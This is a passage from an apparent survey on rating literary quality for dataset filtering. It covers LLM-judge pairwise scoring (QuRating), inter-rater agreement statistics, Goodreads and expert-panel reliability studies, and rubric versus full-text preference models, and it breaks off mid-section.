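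Wettig and colleagues first tested whether GPT-3.5-turbo judged texts better by comparing them than by giving each one a mark. They ranked ten texts by writing style themselves, from the opening of a novel by F. Scott Fitzgerald down to a string of random characters. They used Kendall's tau to measure how well the model's order matched theirs. Tau is 1 if two rankings put every pair in the same order and −1 if they are exact opposites. It was 0.79 for comparisons and 0.61 for marks from 1 to 10. Ten texts that differ so much are an easy test, though, and a current judge model might do better with marks than GPT-3.5-turbo did.

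The full procedure had four steps:

1. They drew 250,000 pairs from 500,000 web documents and cut both texts in a pair to the same length, at most 512 tokens, so that length could not affect the choice.
2. For each pair and criterion, they collected 20 answers from the judge model and showed it the texts in both orders, because it tended to favour a text for its position. The share of answers that favoured text B became a probability, *p*.
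3. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters to give any single text four scores, one per criterion.
4. They ran this trained rater over a collection of 260 billion tokens.

The trained rater learns by minimising, for each pair and criterion,

−p · log σ(s_B − s_A) − (1 − p) · log σ(s_A − s_B)

This is the Bradley–Terry model with a probability in place of a definite winner. If the judge model picks B in 16 of its 20 answers, the loss is smallest when B's score is higher by log 4, or 1.39. The judge model's comparisons cost $2,820 in all, and scoring the whole collection took 520 GPU hours.

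The trained rater agreed with the judge model about writing style on 94.5% of the pairs it had not seen in training, but this measures only how well one model imitates another. Some texts with high scores for educational value were merely about schools and universities. Wettig and colleagues also warn that the scores do not measure literary value.

### How much do two editors agree?

Suppose two editors read the same 100 stories and call each one good or poor. They agree that 20 are good and 50 are poor. They disagree on the other 30, and each editor calls 15 of those good.

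Percentage agreement is the share of stories on which they give the same verdict, here 70 out of 100, or 0.70. Some of this would happen by chance. Each editor calls 35% of the stories good, so two editors who handed out verdicts at random in these proportions would both say good for 0.35 × 0.35 of the stories and both say poor for 0.65 × 0.65. That makes a chance agreement of 0.1225 + 0.4225 = 0.545. Cohen's kappa is the share of the possible agreement beyond chance that the editors achieved:

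κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.34

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one verdict is much more common than the other. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the example of two raters who each put 95% of items in the same category. They would agree on 90.5% of items by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. This could easily happen to raters sorting raw web pages, because most of the pages are junk.

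Kappa in its basic form treats every disagreement alike, which doesn't suit a scale from 1 to 5, where a 4 against a 5 is nearly agreement. Krippendorff's alpha handles this by measuring disagreement instead:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

With alpha, the user chooses how much each disagreement counts. If distances are squared, ratings of 4 and 5 count as a disagreement of 1, and ratings of 1 and 5 as 16. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which are usual when a crowd shares the work. For the two editors, alpha is also 0.34 when every disagreement counts equally.

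The intraclass correlation (ICC) is used for numerical marks. It estimates reliability directly, as the share of the variance in the marks that comes from real differences between the texts rather than from differences between raters or random error. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, lists six versions, which differ in how the raters were chosen and in whether the result describes a single mark or an average of several.

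The ICC can measure either consistency or absolute agreement, and the choice is important. Suppose one editor gives three stories 3, 4 and 5, and a stricter editor gives them 2, 3 and 4. They rank the stories identically, so the ICC for consistency is 1, but the ICC for absolute agreement is only .67. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, because a higher figure for consistency indicates a systematic difference between raters, such as leniency. If both editors rate every story, this difference doesn't affect the ranking, so consistency is the relevant figure. If each story goes to only one editor, its score differs by a point depending on which editor rates it, so absolute agreement is the right measure.

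Most rows of the following table follow *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), which matches coefficients to rating designs.

| Ratings | Suitable coefficient |
|---|---|
| Two raters put every text into unordered categories | Cohen's kappa |
| Two raters use an ordered scale on every text | Weighted kappa, which gives credit for near misses, or Krippendorff's alpha |
| Several raters use categories, with the same number of ratings per text | Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, or Krippendorff's alpha |
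| Some ratings are missing, or the number per text varies | Krippendorff's alpha |
| Raters give numerical marks, and the goal is to know the reliability of one mark or an average | ICC |

There is no agreed value at which any of these measures becomes good enough. James notes that researchers often label ranges of kappa with terms such as "fair" or "substantial", but that the boundaries are disputed. It is more useful to work out how many raters are needed at a given level of agreement.

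### How many raters to hire

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability *R* of an average of *k* ratings, if a single rating has reliability *r*:

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The Spearman–Brown formula for the reliability of an average of *k* ratings follows from how averaging affects variance. Suppose the total variance of one rating is 1, with *r* coming from real differences between texts and 1 − *r* from random error. Averaging *k* ratings doesn't change the first part and divides the second by *k*. The reliability of the average is then r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which simplifies to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r).

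For planning, one solves it for *k*:

k = R(1 − r) / (r(1 − R))

The two editors call the same number of stories good, so their kappa of 0.34 equals the ordinary correlation between their verdicts and can serve as *r*. Reaching a reliability of .80 takes 0.80 × 0.66 / (0.34 × 0.20) = 7.8 editors, which rounds up to eight.

| Reliability of one rating | Raters for .70 | Raters for .80 | Raters for .90 |
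|---|---|---|---|
| .20 | 10 | 16 | 36 |
| .34 | 5 | 8 | 18 |
| .50 | 3 | 4 | 9 |
| .70 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Collecting eight ratings for each of 10,000 stories would take over 6,600 hours at five minutes per rating. Most projects would do better to have people rate a sample properly and then use those ratings to train or check a cheaper rater.

The formula also helps with the choice between marks and comparisons. Verhavert and colleagues estimate that a reliability of .90 takes 26 to 37 comparisons per text. Raters have to read both texts in each comparison, so each text is read 26 to 37 times. Marks would need fewer readings to reach the same reliability if a single mark had a reliability above roughly .20 to .26. This is only a rough guide, because the reliability of both methods varies with the task, but it suggests that marks from careful editors may be the better choice for long texts. Comparisons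 suit short texts and raters who can't keep to a steady scale.

Kinnear and colleagues use the same formula to correct a split-half check. Each half contains only half the judgments, so the correlation between the halves understates the reliability of the whole. With *k* = 2, the formula raises the median correlation in their collection from .79 to .88.

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that the extra raters are as good as the first ones and that their errors are independent. Eight editors who trained at the same magazine may share some errors, in which case their average rating is less reliable than the formula predicts.

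### High agreement for the wrong reasons

Artstein and Poesio point out that raters can agree because they share a prejudice. If both editors consider ghost stories inferior, every ghost story they both reject raises their measured agreement.

Training raters can also increase agreement by changing what they measure. Suppose the two editors get a rubric that calls a story good if every scene has a goal, an obstacle and an outcome. Their kappa might well rise from 0.34 to 0.80, because these features are easier to spot than merit. But the ratings would now measure scene structure, and a fine story in which nothing much happens would fail. Training is still worthwhile when it clears up misunderstandings. For example, part of the editors' disagreement might come from one taking "good" to mean publishable and the other taking it to mean better than average. A useful check is whether the new ratings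 predict the verdicts of good readers who have never seen the rubric.

The easiest way to raise agreement is to discard the stories on which raters disagree. Keeping only the 70 on which the editors agreed would give a kappa of 1 without making either editor any better. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) describes this practice as widespread. In QuRating, for example, Wettig and colleagues trained and tested their rater only on pairs where at least three-quarters of a judge model's answers favoured the same text, which excluded 28% of the pairs judged on writing style. When they tested the same rater only on pairs where at least nine-tenths of the answers favoured the same text, its accuracy rose from 94.5% to 97.3%.

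Dropping those pairs made sense because many of the split verdicts came from the judge model's tendency to choose by position. But 94.5% accuracy on clear cases is weak evidence of accuracy on close calls, which make up most decisions near a cut-off. Accuracy on those could be close to chance.

A single coefficient for a whole project can also hide where raters disagree. Artstein, in a separate chapter on agreement, recommends looking at differences between items and between raters. A kappa of 0.34 could result from moderate disagreement on every story, or from near-perfect agreement on realist stories and none on experimental ones. Only the first case would justify hiring eight editors for every story.

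### Keeping the disagreement

Some researchers who study subjective labels argue that much of the disagreement between raters is information, whereas the approaches above treat it as a fault to reduce. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) describes how this argument developed. In 2015, Aroyo and Welty criticised the assumption that every item has one true label. In 2019, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski found that some disagreement is intrinsic even when raters judge whether one sentence follows from another. In 2022, Davani and colleagues trained models to predict each rater's label separately before combining them.

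Averaging ratings can hide disagreement between readers. Suppose ten readers all give one story a 3, while five give another story a 1 and five give it a 5. Both stories average 3, but the first is probably forgettable and the second might be the most interesting in the collection. Selecting only by the average treats them the same, and a cut-off of 3.5 would reject both.

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement between raters as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and as signal when raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experience. Ratings of literary merit contain both kinds. One way to separate them is to give raters some of the same stories again after a few weeks. A reader who gives a story a 1 both times probably dislikes it, while a change from 1 to 4 is random error.

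In some projects, stable differences between raters account for much of the disagreement. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) split the variance in a set of labels by source and found that ambiguous items explained only part of the disagreement. Much of it came from raters' lasting personal tendencies and from particular pairs of raters who consistently agreed or clashed. Adding more raters of the same kinds would make the average rating steadier, but that average might not match anyone's taste.

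In three studies from Kinnear and colleagues' collection, ordinary people compared samples of coffee, ice cream or pizza, and the scores had a reliability below .80 despite more than 100 comparisons per sample. The low reliability was at least a sign that people's tastes differed. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* notes that the usual reliability estimate can also come out too high when raters hold different standards.

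*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) lists several ways to keep information about rater disagreement. The simplest is a soft label, which records the share of raters who chose each answer. If six of ten readers call a story good, a model trains on 0.6 instead of "good". Other methods give the model a separate output for each rater, or a list of numbers that represents each rater's habits. The share of raters outside the majority, 0.4 in this example, is a simple measure of how divisive a text is.

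Soft labels show how raters' answers were distributed, but *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) points out that this distribution alone reveals little about their reasons. The four readers who called the story poor may have hated its ending, or they may all have found it a borderline case. Asking raters for a sentence of explanation would help, but it would make rating slower.

The main drawback of keeping disagreement is that measuring it takes many ratings. With three readers per story, a story that half of all readers like will get a unanimous verdict 25% of the time, while a story that 90% of readers like will get a split verdict 27% of the time. Three ratings therefore can't show which stories are divisive, although they can contribute to a usable average.

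A builder who preserves the disagreement among readers still has to decide which stories to keep. One option is to select most of the collection by average rating and reserve some places for stories that a minority of readers loved. That would let in more bad stories, since a few careless 5s look the same as real enthusiasm. Selecting by the average alone avoids this but loses the stories that only some readers would love.

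Whichever policy the builder chooses, it makes sense to store every rating with the date and an anonymous identifier for the rater. This takes almost no effort and lets the builder check for drift and leniency later, or estimate how reliable each rater is.

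## How far readers, critics and experts agree about literary merit

Whether to average away readers' disagreement or keep it depends on what they disagree about. A reader's rating of a book can be split into five parts:

rating = leniency + general quality + group taste + personal taste + random error

Leniency is how generously the reader rates all books. General quality is how much readers as a whole admire this particular book. Group taste is how much more or less one kind of reader admires it than readers as a whole do, and personal taste is how much a single reader's opinion of it differs from the group's. All five probably exist, and the argument about literary merit is over which are large.

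### Three views of merit

Some people hold that certain texts are better for everyone. Writing is a learned skill, and Rosenbusch and Korthals (2025), in *Are some books better than others?*, cite an analysis suggesting that many authors do their best writing only after more than a decade in the profession. It would be hard to explain what those authors had been learning if no text were better than another in general. Some books have also kept their appeal for centuries and in many countries. Schools and fashion can keep such books in print, but they don't easily explain why people with so little in common still enjoy them.

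Others think quality exists only within groups of readers, because people who have read a lot respond to things that others don't notice. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Write Like Borges?* (2025), a study of very short stories in Spanish, literary experts were more likely to recognise allusions and depth of theme, while occasional readers tended to focus on readability and entertainment. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) models individual readers' preferences from measurable features of the texts in five datasets. The readers fell into two main clusters, which corresponded closely to expertise.

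The most sceptical view is that quality exists only for each individual reader. The same person may love a book at ten and loathe it at thirty. People also read for different purposes, and someone who wants to be frightened isn't making a mistake by disliking a quiet novel that critics admire. If so, even an average of a million ratings would measure only popularity.

### Half a million ratings on Goodreads

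Rosenbusch and Korthals tested these views on Goodreads, a website where readers rate books from one to five stars. They picked users at random and collected up to 20 ratings from each, which gave them 566,121 ratings from 67,012 readers, covering 49,674 books.

Rosenbusch and Korthals fitted a multilevel model, which gives every reader and every book its own offset from the overall average and estimates how much of the variance in ratings comes from each set of offsets. Differences between books accounted for 3.53% of the variance and differences between readers for 30.28%. Neither explained the remaining 66.19%. Based on earlier research on written jokes, they had predicted that books would account for 5% to 9%, so readers agreed even less about books than expected.

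The 30.28% reflects differences in how leniently readers rate, so someone who gives every book five stars adds to it without disagreeing with anyone about which book is better. Disagreement about particular books is in the remaining 66.19%, along with random error. The model can't separate group taste, personal taste and error because it has only one rating per reader for each book. The figures show that general quality is a small part of a star rating, but not whether the rest is mostly taste or mostly carelessness.

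Rosenbusch and Korthals repeated the analysis on subsets of the data. For the within-genre row below, they kept only ratings from readers who had given four or five stars to at least two books of the same genre. They counted reviewers as experienced if they had rated more than ten books and written more than five reviews.

| Ratings included | Variance due to the book | Variance due to the reader |
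|---|---|---|
| All | 3.53% | 30.28% |
| Fiction only | 3.23% | 29.61% |
| Within a genre the reader likes | 3.86% | 22.63% |
| Without readers who gave every book the same rating | 4.3% | 23.14% |
| Experienced reviewers only | 7.67% | 18.19% |

The book's share barely changed in the within-genre row, but it should have risen sharply if merit existed mainly within genres. This is a weak test, because most people who rate a horror novel probably already like horror. The book's share doubled among experienced reviewers, which fits the idea that expertise divides readers more than genre does, though these reviewers may just rate more carefully.

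Rosenbusch and Korthals also analysed 58,199 written reviews, because these take more effort than star ratings. A small language model classified each review as positive or negative. The reviewer accounted for 13.85% of the variance and the book for 4.14%, still a more than threefold difference.

They then had GPT-4o, a larger model, record what 26,699 reviews of fiction mentioned, such as boredom, confusion, the characters or the author's style. If one reviewer reported feeling addicted to a book, another reviewer of the same book was about 1.5 times as likely to report it too. But a reviewer who had said this about one book was twice as likely to say it about a different one. Readers therefore seem to differ in what they look for, as well as in how much they like what they find. This is probably the study's best evidence for the most sceptical view.

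### How many readers a book needs

The book's share of the variance is the reliability of a single rating, so the Spearman–Brown formula from the previous section gives the number of ratings needed. For a reliability of .80, the formula reduces to

k = 4(1 − r) / r

With ratings from ordinary readers, *r* is 0.0353, and k = 4 × 0.9647 / 0.0353 = 109.3, or about 110 ratings per book.

Subtracting each reader's own average from their ratings removes leniency and leaves 69.72% of the original variance. The book still accounts for 3.53 percentage points of that, so *r* rises to 0.051 and the number of ratings needed is 4 × 66.19 / 3.53, or about 75. For experienced reviewers, the same calculation gives 4 × 92.33 / 7.67 = 48.2, or about 49 ratings, with leniency included, and 4 × 74.14 / 7.67 = 38.7, or about 39, with it removed.

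| Raters | Ratings for a reliability of .80 | Ratings needed without leniency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readers | 110 | 75 |
| Experienced reviewers | 49 | 39 |

The figures with leniency removed are slightly optimistic. The readers in this dataset had about eight ratings each, so their averages are noisy. Subtracting each reader's average is also unfair to books whose readers rate only their favourites, because it treats good choices as leniency.

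Collecting 110 ratings for each of 10,000 stories would take more than 90,000 hours at five minutes per rating. Even a perfectly reliable average would predict the next reader's rating poorly. Its correlation would be .19 (the square root of 0.0353) with one ordinary reader's rating and .28 with one experienced reviewer's. An average can therefore be a good measure of general quality but nearly useless for recommending a book to a friend.

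### Why Goodreads may understate agreement

Rosenbusch and Korthals conclude that it is justifiable to hold that quality exists only for the individual reader, a view they call extreme perspectivism. But several features of their data probably make agreement look lower than it is.

Every book in the main analysis had been published. Agents and editors have usually rejected the manuscripts that almost everyone would dislike, so the remaining books differ less in quality. Suppose the stories on an open website vary three times as widely in quality as these books, while readers are just as lenient and inconsistent. The variance due to the text would then be nine times as large (31.77 instead of 3.53), and the number of ratings needed would fall from 110 to about 12 (4 × 96.47 / 31.77).

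Readers also choose their books, and people who expect to hate a novel rarely open it, so its rating comes mainly from those who like that kind of book. This raises the ratings of books with narrow appeal and makes ratings more similar across all books.

Goodreads doesn't ask for proof that a user has read a book, so some ratings may reflect a film version or a wish to look well read. This doesn't seem to be the main problem, since the book's share was only slightly higher in the written reviews.

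Finally, star ratings mostly measure enjoyment, and a reader can admire a book without enjoying it. *The Riddle of Literary Quality* (Van Dalen-Oskam) describes a large survey of Dutch readers that asked about both. *Measuring Literary Quality* (Feldkamp, Bizzoni and colleagues, 2024) reports that these readers agreed more about how literary a novel was than about how enjoyable it was. Some of that agreement may come from a novel's reputation, which readers often know before they start.

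### Experts who agree

Psychologists who study creativity have found much stronger agreement. They often use the consensual assessment technique, which Teresa Amabile introduced in 1982. Judges who know a field independently rate a set of works for creativity. They get no rubric and don't have to explain their ratings, and they compare the works with one another rather than with an outside standard.

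Baer, Kaufman and Gentile (2004), in *Extension of the Consensual Assessment Technique to Nonparallel Creative Products*, applied it to 103 stories, 103 personal narratives and 102 poems by American eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14 years old. Thirteen judges rated every text on a six-point scale. They were writers, editors, writing teachers and psychologists, all of whom had read pupils' creative writing before. The reliability of the panel's average was .940 for the stories, .957 for the narratives and .868 for the poems. (The measure was coefficient alpha, which is different from Krippendorff's alpha and ignores leniency.)

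Those figures describe 13 judges together. Solving the Spearman–Brown formula for a single judge gives

r = R / (k − (k − 1)R)

For the stories, the reliability of a single judge is 0.940 / (13 − 12 × 0.940) = .55. For the poems it is .34, the same as for the two invented editors in the previous section. Four judges would be enough to reach a reliability of .80 on the stories, and eight would be enough on the poems.

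Baer and colleagues also correlated the ratings of three randomly chosen pairs of judges for each kind of writing. These correlations averaged .76 for stories and .66 for poems, well above the .55 and .34 implied by the alphas. The lower figures are the safer estimates because the alphas use all 78 possible pairs of the 13 judges.

### How both results can hold

Part of the contrast comes from comparing the average of 13 judges with a single Goodreads rating. The table compares both on the same basis, with leniency removed throughout.

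| Raters and texts | Reliability of one rating | Reliability of 13 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary readers, published books | .05 | .41 |
| Experienced reviewers, published books | .09 | .57 |
| Expert judges, pupils' poems | .34 | .87 |
| Expert judges, pupils' stories | .55 | .94 |

Much of the gap remains. Baer and colleagues think their figures are unusually high because their pupils ranged widely in ability, coming from all over the country and from every educational level. For the pupils' stories, the variance due to the text is 1.2 times the error variance. For experienced Goodreads reviewers it is 0.10 times, which is 11.6 times smaller. If the experts were no more consistent than those reviewers, the stories would have to vary 3.4 times (the square root of 11.6) as widely as published books. That seems plausible for a mixture of gifted and struggling 13-year-olds, but neither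 study measured it.

A shared prompt should also help judges agree, though it isn't essential. When everyone writes about the same picture, a judge who dislikes ghost stories has fewer chances to show it. Most earlier research with the technique used shared prompts. Baer and colleagues deliberately did not, yet their judges agreed more than those in almost all of that research. However, these judges rated stories only against stories and poems only against poems, whereas Goodreads users rate cookbooks and thrillers on one scale. The judges also all answered the same question, about creativity.

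Experts don't always agree this well. *CLIN* (2026) reports ratings of short Persian literary texts, some by people and some by language models. The average of five raters' scores had a reliability of .49 for creativity and .40 for originality. At that level of agreement, it would take about 21 raters to reach .80 for creativity.

The open website's 10,000 stories are probably more like the pupils' writing than like published books, so a few careful editors could separate the good from the bad fairly well. But once they have discarded the weaker stories, the rest are more alike, and the editors will agree less about them. Reliability measured on the whole collection therefore overstates how well the editors can rank a shortlist.

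### Experts against ordinary readers

Experts may agree because some texts are better for everyone, or because experts are one group with a shared taste. To tell which, researchers need to have another group judge the same texts.

Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008), in *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, had ten published poets and 106 students rate the creativity of 205 very short science-fiction poems, which other students had written in ten minutes. With both panels adjusted to ten raters, the poets' average rating had a reliability of .80 and the students' had a reliability of .58.

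The two groups' averages correlated at only .22. Random error lowers any correlation, but one can correct for it by dividing by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Before the adjustment these were .832 for the poets and .935 for the full group of students, so the corrected figure is

0.216 / √(0.832 × 0.935) = 0.24

Adding more raters of the same kinds would therefore hardly have increased the agreement between the groups. The students rated fairly consistently, but they were mostly measuring something different from what the poets were measuring.

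*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) describes an even sharper split, though over article summaries rather than literature. One crowd worker's ratings correlated at .61 to .63 with the rest of the crowd's, but experts' ratings correlated with the crowd's at no more than .07. The crowd's ratings varied with the article and not with the system that summarised it, so the workers may have been rating how interesting the article was.

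The gap between groups also depends on the texts. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), experts preferred human-written passages to a prompted model's imitations 82.7% of the time, while lay readers did so 44.0% of the time. When the imitations came from models fine-tuned on books, both groups preferred the AI text, experts 62.2% of the time and lay readers 68.9%. Expertise is also a matter of degree. Kaufman and colleagues mention earlier research in which gifted high-school students with a strong interest in writing agreed well with each other and gave ratings that correlated with those of experts.

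These results suggest that literary quality is partly specific to groups of readers, and more general when the texts range from very bad to very good. They do not show that the experts are right. Haiying Long and colleagues analysed 84 studies that used consensual assessment, and found that the methods varied widely and did not necessarily establish validity (University of Kansas, *Study finds common creativity assessment in education may not be completely valid*). Anyone who uses expert ratings as the criterion is choosing whose taste to follow, and should document that choice.

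### Prizes, canons, sales and stars

Few collections come with expert ratings, so a book's public record is a possible substitute. Feldkamp and colleagues compared 14 measures from such records on more than 9,000 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. The table gives averages for some of the groups.

| Novels | Goodreads stars | US libraries holding a copy | Translations |
|---|---|---|---|
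| Whole collection | 3.75 | 536 | 6.6 |
| By authors in the Norton Anthology | 3.74 | 688 | 22.1 |
| By authors often taught in English courses | 3.78 | 738 | 25.2 |
| By Nobel Prize winners | 3.81 | 811 | 32.0 |
| Pulitzer winners and finalists | 3.91 | 1,499 | 34.0 |
| Bestsellers | 3.94 | 1,291 | 43.0 |
| By winners of romance awards | 4.09 | 1,078 | 11.7 |

The Norton Anthology is a standard textbook of English and American literature, and novels by writers it includes get almost exactly the average star rating. James Joyce's *Ulysses* has 3.75 stars, while *The Hunger Games* has more than 4.3. Random error can't explain this, because a typical book in this collection has 14,000 ratings, and an average of that many has a reliability above .99. But the ratings depend on who reads each book. Romance readers rate romances, while many people who rate *Ulysses* may have read it for a course.

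Feldkamp and colleagues found two loose clusters. One contains Goodreads and audiobook ratings together with library holdings, and the other contains the anthology, the course lists, a publisher's classics series and the Nobel Prize. Prizes for science fiction, fantasy and romance overlap little with either cluster. Bestsellers are closer to the canon than to the star ratings.

These clusters only partly separate experts from the public. When Goodreads users vote for "classics" or for the best books of the twentieth century, their lists overlap with the anthology and the course lists, but the site's star ratings do not favour those authors. Many readers can apparently judge a book's standing separately from their own enjoyment of it. An editor who is asked "Is this good?" may judge either one, so the instructions should specify which.

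Each measure has its own bias. Marketing and fame affect sales, and winning a prize can lower a book's average rating because it attracts readers whom the book doesn't suit. The canon lists here mostly count every novel by a listed author as canonical, including the weak ones. Walsh and Antoniak (2021) note in *The Goodreads "Classics"* that scholars now tend to see a canon as a product of cultural selection, which depends partly on who had the power to select.

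The literary canon probably isn't arbitrary. Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues (2024), in *Good Books are Complex Matters*, trained a program to recognise canonical, prizewinning and bestselling novels from features such as vocabulary, sentence difficulty and the rise and fall of emotion. The program distinguished these novels from others more easily than it distinguished the three categories from each other. The three categories may share some features that readers value, though the program could also have picked up conventions that publishers and juries reward.

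### The prizewinner that publishers rejected

Jerzy Kosinski's novel *Steps* won the National Book Award in 1969. In 1975 Chuck Ross, a freelance writer, sent 21 typed pages of it to four publishers under an invented name, and all four declined. He sent out the whole text two years later, and 14 publishers and 13 literary agents failed to recognise it, according to Time's *Polish Joke*. Random House, which had published the novel nine years earlier, replied with a form letter.

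This story is weak evidence that literary merit is an illusion, though people often tell it as proof. One agent replied that there was no time to read unsolicited fiction, and another had no record of receiving the manuscript. A third called it "too fragmented and dreamlike to be a good commercial bet", which is a prediction about sales. Houghton Mifflin, Kosinski's own publisher at the time, admired the style and compared it to Kosinski's, but found the manuscript unsatisfactory as a whole. The test also had no comparison group of ordinary manuscripts, almost all of which would have been rejected too.

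The case is more useful as evidence of how weak a signal rejection is. Suppose publishers accept 1 in 1,000 ordinary unsolicited manuscripts and 10 in 1,000 excellent ones. An acceptance then makes the odds that a manuscript is excellent ten times higher. A rejection lowers those odds by only about 0.9% (0.990 / 0.999 = 0.991), and even 27 independent rejections lower them by only 22%. Where acceptance is this rare, a dataset that labels rejected texts as bad and accepted ones as good will have far more noise in its "bad" labels than in its "good" ones.

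## Scoring literary merit with written criteria or a trained model

An experienced editor can often tell within minutes which of two stories is better but struggle to explain why. There are two ways to have a program rank 10,000 stories despite this difficulty. One is to break merit into a rubric with items such as "the dialogue sounds natural", have a person or a judge model rate each story on each item, and combine the ratings. The other is to train a model directly on choices people have made, so that it learns which features of the texts predict those choices.

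A rubric needs few labelled examples, and people can read it, argue about it and change it. But it leaves out anything nobody thought to write down. A trained model can learn patterns that no one has put into words, but it usually needs thousands of human choices, and some of the patterns it learns will be biases.

### Three models of the same votes

Spangher and colleagues compared the two approaches on CreativePreferences, which has 42 prediction tasks in seven fields, including code, law, fiction and humour.

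In the main fiction task, a model has to distinguish r/WritingPrompts stories that scored at least 10 from those that scored less. The high-scoring stories were 1.30 times as long, so Spangher and colleagues balanced the two groups by length. They also removed 1,957 moderator notices from the low-scoring group. This left 96,080 stories, half in each group. They kept all the stories that answered the same prompt in the same part of the data, so a model couldn't do well in testing by remembering which prompts had been popular.

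They built three kinds of model:

- The **program model** uses only checks that ordinary code can run. One of these estimates the shape of the plot from the paragraphing and from whether verbs become denser.
- The **criteria model** adds rubric items, which a judge model scores after reading the whole text. The most predictive items for stories included deliberate contrasts of image and tone, a rhythm that holds up when read aloud, and small tensions that keep the reader turning pages.
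- The **full-text model** learns from the stories themselves, along with their scores on the criteria.

Some of the criteria came from a bank of 53,413 that people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules. Language models proposed the rest, for example by reading labeled stories and suggesting what might explain the differences in their labels.

Spangher and colleagues measure success by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random preferred text above a random non-preferred one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

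### Removing cues that have nothing to do with merit

The full-text model could win this comparison unfairly because it can use any feature that correlates with votes. To check for spurious cues, Spangher and colleagues scrambled texts to see whether a model could still predict the outcome. They also looked for features that predict votes only because a third factor affects both. For example, if horror prompts attract both first-person stories and more votes, first-person narration will look like a merit. Finally, they asked a language model whether each suspicious feature reflected the quality of the work or only its circumstances. They tested the procedure by planting false cues, such as a footnote mark on 55% of the popular jokes and 15% of the others, and it found them all.

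They then corrected for the cues by stratifying, stripping or regression, the methods described earlier.

Spangher and colleagues' data on very short fiction shows how much a hidden cue can inflate a classifier's score. Each year a guest editor picks 50 stories from the longlist of Wigleaf, an online magazine. The researchers first downloaded the chosen stories from live websites where they could, but took the others from an internet archive. The source of a page alone predicted the editor's choice with an AUC of 0.90. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.799, but fell to 0.541 when they took every story from the archive.

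### What the criteria missed

| Model of story votes | AUC |
|---|---|
| Criteria model with 8 metrics | 0.607 |
| Criteria model with 144 metrics | 0.665 |
| Criteria model, estimated ceiling | 0.668 |
| Full-text model before correction | 0.79 |
| Full-text model, estimated floor after correction | 0.73 |

Adding criteria helped at first, but the gains had almost stopped by 144 criteria. The full-text model got worse as Spangher and colleagues removed up to 70 spurious cues, but it still did better than the criteria-based model. They call the difference between the two models the articulability gap.

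The size of the gap depends on which full-text figure one uses. Spangher and colleagues report that criteria account for 57% of the predictable preference in crowd-rated stories. This matches the uncorrected AUC, 0.792 to three places:

(0.665 − 0.5) / (0.792 − 0.5) = 0.57

With the estimated limits after correction, the share is higher:

(0.668 − 0.5) / (0.73 − 0.5) = 0.73

The gap shrinks from about 0.13 to 0.06. The corrections may have removed some real merit, so the true gap could lie between those figures. Either way, a good set of criteria captures more than half of what a model can predict about these votes.

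One cue remained in the data, because writers of popular stories more often add a note after posting. Such notes appear in 1,439 of the high-scoring stories (about 3.0%) and 866 of the others (about 1.8%). This difference alone would give an AUC of only 0.506, so it can't explain much of the gap.

### What the gap costs when choosing stories

AUC compares stories from across the whole collection, but a builder may want the best story for each prompt. Spangher and colleagues measure the cost of using criteria for this with selection regret:

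regret = (1/N) Σ (y_full − y_criteria)

For each of *N* prompts, y_full is 1 if readers favoured the story that the full-text model ranks first, and 0 otherwise. The other term is defined the same way for the criteria model's top-ranked story. For stories, the regret was 0.061 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.107). Over 1,000 prompts, the full-text model would pick a story readers favoured about 61 more times than the criteria model would.

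When the two models picked different stories, the full-text model picked the readers' favourite 1.5 times as often as the criteria model did. Together, these figures imply that only the full-text model picked the favourite on about 183 of the 1,000 prompts, and only the criteria model did on about 122. So although the criteria model is worse overall, it often picks the favourite when the full-text model doesn't.

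The two models also favour different qualities in a story. Both ranked 22 stories, most of them AI-written, for a prompt about a necromancer. The criteria model's first choice was a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and had top marks for escalation and payoff. The full-text model's was a first-person account with no dialogue. Each model ranked the other's first choice around tenth. Across 7,236 generated stories, the criteria model favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full-text model favoured rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. Nobody collected human ratings of these stories, so the comparison doesn't show which model's preferences are better.

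### Why expert lists showed no gap

Spangher and colleagues found no gap on expert best-of lists. This fits a broader pattern in the data, where the gap tends to be larger when more people take part in a decision. One possible explanation is that experts judge by criteria they can state, while crowds respond to something harder to describe.

Another possible explanation is that the Wigleaf stories gave the full-text model too little to learn from. There were only 1,246 to train on, and all of them had made the longlist, so they probably differed less in quality than stories on an open forum. A model trained on them may not discover anything that the criteria missed. Low predictability doesn't explain the gaps in general, because across tasks the relative size of the gap was almost unrelated to how well the full-text model predicted the outcome. But a single list of this kind is weak evidence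 that a rubric can replace an expert.

### Does the gap come from tacit knowledge?

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people have but can't put into words, such as how to balance on a bicycle. Spangher and colleagues suggest that the articulability gap may partly reflect tacit knowledge shared by a community of readers, but they say they have not proved this. They argue by elimination, so their conclusion depends on how well they ruled out other explanations.

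The most obvious alternative is that they missed some criteria. They estimated the value of undiscovered criteria with a method that ecologists use to count unseen species. If the last round of searching raised the AUC by *G*, and a share μ of its proposals were new, the remaining criteria should add at most about

G · μ / (1 − μ)

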